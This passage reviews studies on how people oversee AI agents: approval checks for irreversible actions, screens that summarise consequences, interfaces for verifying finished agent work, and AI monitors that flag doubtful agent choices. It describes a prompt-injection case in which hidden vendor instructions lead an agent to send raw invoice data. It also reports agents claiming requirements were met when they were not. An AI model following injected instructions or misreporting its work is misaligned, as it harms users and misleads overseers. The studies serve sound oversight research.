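A separate check on irreversible actions covers some of these cases. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed. Participants wanted such checks for payments and emails, but six of the 12 thought adding an item to a shopping cart shouldn't need approval.

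*When Should Users Check?* recommends exploring mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent seems. The paper's model accounts only for time, so following it alone could allow a reliable agent to delete files without asking.

Making an action reversible may take less time than reviewing it. If the agent works on a copy of the files, or the user makes a backup first, a bad deletion takes minutes to fix instead of days, whether or not anyone read the plan. Copies and backups can't undo a payment or a sent email, so the extra minute of review is easier to justify for plans that include them.

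## Which changes to the review screen help people catch more?

Showing people more of the relevant facts seems to help them catch bad proposals, and organizing those facts well lets them check faster. It is much less clear whether better organization also helps them catch more bad proposals. In two of the three experiments that tried it, people became more confident but not reliably more accurate. None of these experiments had people approve a plan before the agent started work, so applying the results to plans is an inference.

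### The same facts, arranged by consequence

An action can look harmless when the user approves it because the problem arose several steps earlier. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains raw invoice rows.

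The researchers compared four screens for approving such requests. Each of their 80 unpaid volunteers used one screen for 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions. The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action, and the detailed prompt added details such as the exact file and recipient. The chronological log added the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done so far.

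The consequence screen arranged the same facts as the log differently. It showed the user's restriction, quoted, at the top. Directly above the decision buttons, it combined the relevant events into one statement: the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give the auditor that file. The statement did not label this a violation, so reviewers still had to compare it with the restriction. They could also open the events behind the statement.

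| Screen | Unsafe actions rejected | Legitimate actions rejected | Median time | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| Detailed prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
| Consequence screen | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

Each percentage in the two rejection columns comes from 120 decisions. Reviewers rejected more legitimate actions as the screens became more informative, but greater suspicion can explain only part of the improvement. They also got better at telling legitimate actions from those they should reject, with sensitivity (d′) rising from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.8 with the consequence screen.

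Most of the improvement came from the additional facts. Comparing the log with the consequence screen isolates the effect of organization, but the result is inconclusive. After statistical adjustment, people approved unsafe actions 7.9 percentage points less often with the consequence screen, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. They also approved legitimate actions 1.7 points less often, with an interval from 10.9 points less to 7.5 points more. The evidence that they decided faster, by about five seconds per decision, is slightly stronger. Their confidence also matched their accuracy a little more closely with the consequence screen.

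The consequence screen made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with either screen. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. The numbers are small, but reviewers most need help with this kind of problem.

The fuller screens would also be much less efficient in a product where unsafe actions are rare. If 1 action in 100 were unsafe and the rates in the table still held, the consequence screen would add about an hour and a half of reading and about 19 needless rejections for each additional unsafe action it stopped, compared with the conventional prompt. That could be worthwhile for payments or confidential files, but hardly for routine commands.

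The volunteers also saw only correct consequence statements. In a product, software would have to work out the consequences, and in a separate test without people, the software detected 107 of 120 violations. If reviewers rejected 76% of the detected violations and missed all the others, they would catch about 68% overall, the same as with the plain log. The new screen would improve on the log only if reviewers also caught some violations that the software missed.

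### Checking an agent's work afterwards

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how people verify work by the web agent Magentic-UI. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and checked its results. In the other two, they judged answers from finished runs, so they were not deciding whether the agent should act.

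The first study used the same pizza, tuna recipe and aquarium tasks that Mozannar and colleagues describe, and probably reports on the same sessions. Participants could edit the plan, watch the browser and read a detailed record of the agent's steps, yet 10 of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct total. In the pizza task, one person read in the record that the cart held three items and believed it, although the browser showed two.

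Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter summaries:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

People recognized 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the cited summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. They accepted 11 of 12 correct answers with the flowchart, 10 of 12 with the summary and all 12 with the specification. Tasks took almost nine minutes each with the specification, compared with six and a half with the other designs. Each design had its own set of tasks, so some of these differences may be due to the tasks.

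The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible outline can hide a mistake in how the agent carried out a step. The flowchart focused most on the outline and had the lowest detection rate.

In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original record. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

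People caught no more errors with the new interface, although overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that accuracy rose because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the original record and none with the new interface. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original record. That difference is moderate, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

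People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, by an average of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. With the original record, people who accepted an answer rated their confidence at 5.0 when the answer was right and 3.6 when it was wrong. With the new interface, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.8, so users' confidence became a much less useful guide to when they should double-check.

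Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found a similar pattern in *HANSEL*, which gave 14 people the web pages that supported an agent's answer. The pages kept the agent's filters and search terms, so a user could see, for example, that the agent had searched the wrong town and correct the search there. The comparison interface showed ordinary source links, and both interfaces included a record of the agent's steps. Each participant checked eight answers, four of them wrong.

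| Change tested | Bad items caught | Good items rejected | Time | Confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log to consequence screen | 67.5% to 75.8% | 12.5% to 14.2% | 39 to 33 s | Different measure |
| Step record to requirements and assumptions | 54% to 54% | 8% to 0% | 233 to 221 s | 4.17 to 4.60 |
| Source links to live evidence pages | 61% to 68% | 11% to 4% | 168 to 130 s | 4.82 to 6.05 |

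The rows aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues required participants to submit the right answer, so their figures measure how often people corrected a wrong answer, which is harder than rejecting it. Their times cover only tasks that people got right. The increase from 61% to 68% is two answers out of 28, far too small to be reliable, but the gains in speed and confidence were statistically significant.

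Faster checking is a benefit, because people who can check an answer in two minutes may check more answers. But people who feel much surer while missing about as many errors may stop checking sooner. Neither experiment followed people long enough to show which happens.

### A second AI that points out doubtful choices

Agents make many choices without telling the user. A second AI system could look for the important ones and ask the user about them, so the user would answer a few questions instead of reading a long plan or record. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well current language models can do this for coding agents in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*

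One of their tests uses sessions from SWE-chat in which the developer later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor, the model doing the checking, is given the session only up to that point and has to find the choice the developer most needed to confirm. In one example, the agent's clean-up routine risked deleting saved data the developer wanted to keep.

To measure false alarms, Sun and colleagues gave three monitors 50 sessions that contained a choice worth raising and 50 that didn't. The results below are for monitors that also had software that grouped related events in the record, which generally improved their performance. The last column is a calculation that assumes 1 session in 10 contains a choice worth raising.

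| Monitor | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it shouldn't | Share of alerts worth reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 27% |

GPT-5.6 Luna has a high detection rate only because it flags nearly everything. Its alerts would be barely more informative than picking sessions at random, so users would probably learn to dismiss them. GLM-5.3 is much more selective but misses almost half of the choices. More context alone may not fix this. In every failure the researchers audited in the main test on these sessions, the monitor already had the relevant evidence but misjudged it.

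The monitors did better when they compared a finished program with an incomplete description of what it should do. They had to recognize when the program depended on a rule missing from the description, such as how to score unanswered questions. They detected 76% to 84% of these cases, with false-alarm rates of 16% to 22%. Looking for gaps in a request is closer to plan review, although the monitors could also read the finished code.

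Sun and colleagues also describe one case in which a check was added before execution. The plan required Codex to choose the best threshold for a classifier but didn't define "best". One threshold gave 70% accuracy and found every positive case. The other gave 80% accuracy but found only a third of them. Without the check, Codex chose the more accurate threshold and explained its assumption after delivering the result. With the check, it stopped and asked which measure mattered more.

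The user chose accuracy, so the question probably didn't change the result. But someone screening for a dangerous disease might have answered differently, and would have needed to know about the choice before relying on the classifier. This is a single demonstration, with one run for each version. Codex also reviewed its own plan, using a checklist and tools, so the review wasn't an independent second opinion.

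The researchers did not test whether people make better decisions when they see a monitor's findings. The closest evidence on plans comes from *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), in which Ghosh and colleagues tested a prompt that asked users to do some of the monitor's work themselves by naming assumptions.

### Will people defer to the checker too?

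Someone who approves a plan because it looks competent may trust a checker for the same reason. If the checker finds nothing, the user may assume the plan is sound and read it less carefully. Adding a checker could therefore lead users to catch fewer of the flaws it misses.

The third verification study shows how an aid can mislead in this way. The researchers wrote its requirement checks by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface displayed it as met. The researchers suspect the green ticks contributed to people's false confidence. Participants also tended to check parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, while missing an error elsewhere.

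What an AI assistant shows people seems to affect whether they trust it too much. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written text. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. For plans, this favours a checker that shows the user the conflicting lines in the request and the plan over one that declares the plan safe or unsafe.

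*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people benefit from AI suggestions mainly when the suggestions are right. On questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong. The suggestions apparently didn't make people worse at the questions the model got wrong, but they didn't reliably help people correct it either.

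Xu and colleagues also tried breaking each question into parts and asking people mainly about the parts where the model was unsure. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three sets of questions that divide easily, but did not improve deception detection. A checker might do better by asking the user a specific question ("Should the agent delete the old backups as well?") than by giving a general opinion of the plan. This would work only if the checker could identify where it was unsure, so it would not help when the checker and the agent misread the request in the same way.

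These results don't rule out using a checker. A user who would have approved the plan unread loses little by deferring to a checker that catches half the flaws, but a careful user who defers to it may miss flaws they would otherwise have caught. An experiment could measure both effects by giving people flawed plans with and without a checker's comments, and making the checker miss some of the flaws. Comparing how often people catch those missed flaws with and without the comments would show how much the checker reduces their own scrutiny.

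### Length, order and emphasis in a plan

The following suggestions are inferences, because the experiments tested how people approve single actions or check finished work, not how they review plans. The experiments also changed several features of the screen at once, so the effects of length, order and emphasis are hard to separate.

The review screen should probably show a short plan first, with details the user can expand. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 agent runs and found that only about a quarter of the 1,177 steps were needed to verify the answers. If plans are similar, users could skip most routine steps. But the flowchart's poor results suggest that a brief outline of sensible steps isn't enough. The short version should focus on choices the user might dispute, such as which files the agent will delete or which price it will use if it can't find the official one.

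The review screen should probably begin with the user's requirements and restrictions, in the user's original words, followed by the agent's assumptions and any actions that are hard to undo. Routine steps can come last. This order would put the most important material where people tend to look most closely, and would make a missing requirement easier to spot than it is in a list of steps. Repeating the most serious consequence beside the approve button, as the consequence screen did, might also help.

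The wording should emphasize what the plan will do. In the currency task used by He and colleagues, most people failed to repair a plan that listed two transactions but would carry out only one. A line such as "This plan will buy 10,000 euros but will not sell any dollars" would have made the flaw obvious even to people who didn't know the agent's rules. For the TV repair, a similar line would be "The agent has no tool for sending you the reservation number."

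Software can produce such lines only if it knows how the agent turns steps into actions. The consequence screen used a trusted record of what the agent had already done, but a plan contains only the agent's description of what it intends to do. Predicted consequences are therefore less certain, and the screen should mark as unknown anything the software couldn't establish, instead of giving it a green tick. If a risk depends on several steps, the screen should probably show how they connect, since a single sentence didn't help in those cases.

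Some choices can't appear in a plan, however well its author arranges it. Someone planning the aquarium task might not have known that the agent would fail to find the youth price. The plan could include an instruction to stop and ask if a price is missing, but the user would still have to decide what to do during the work.
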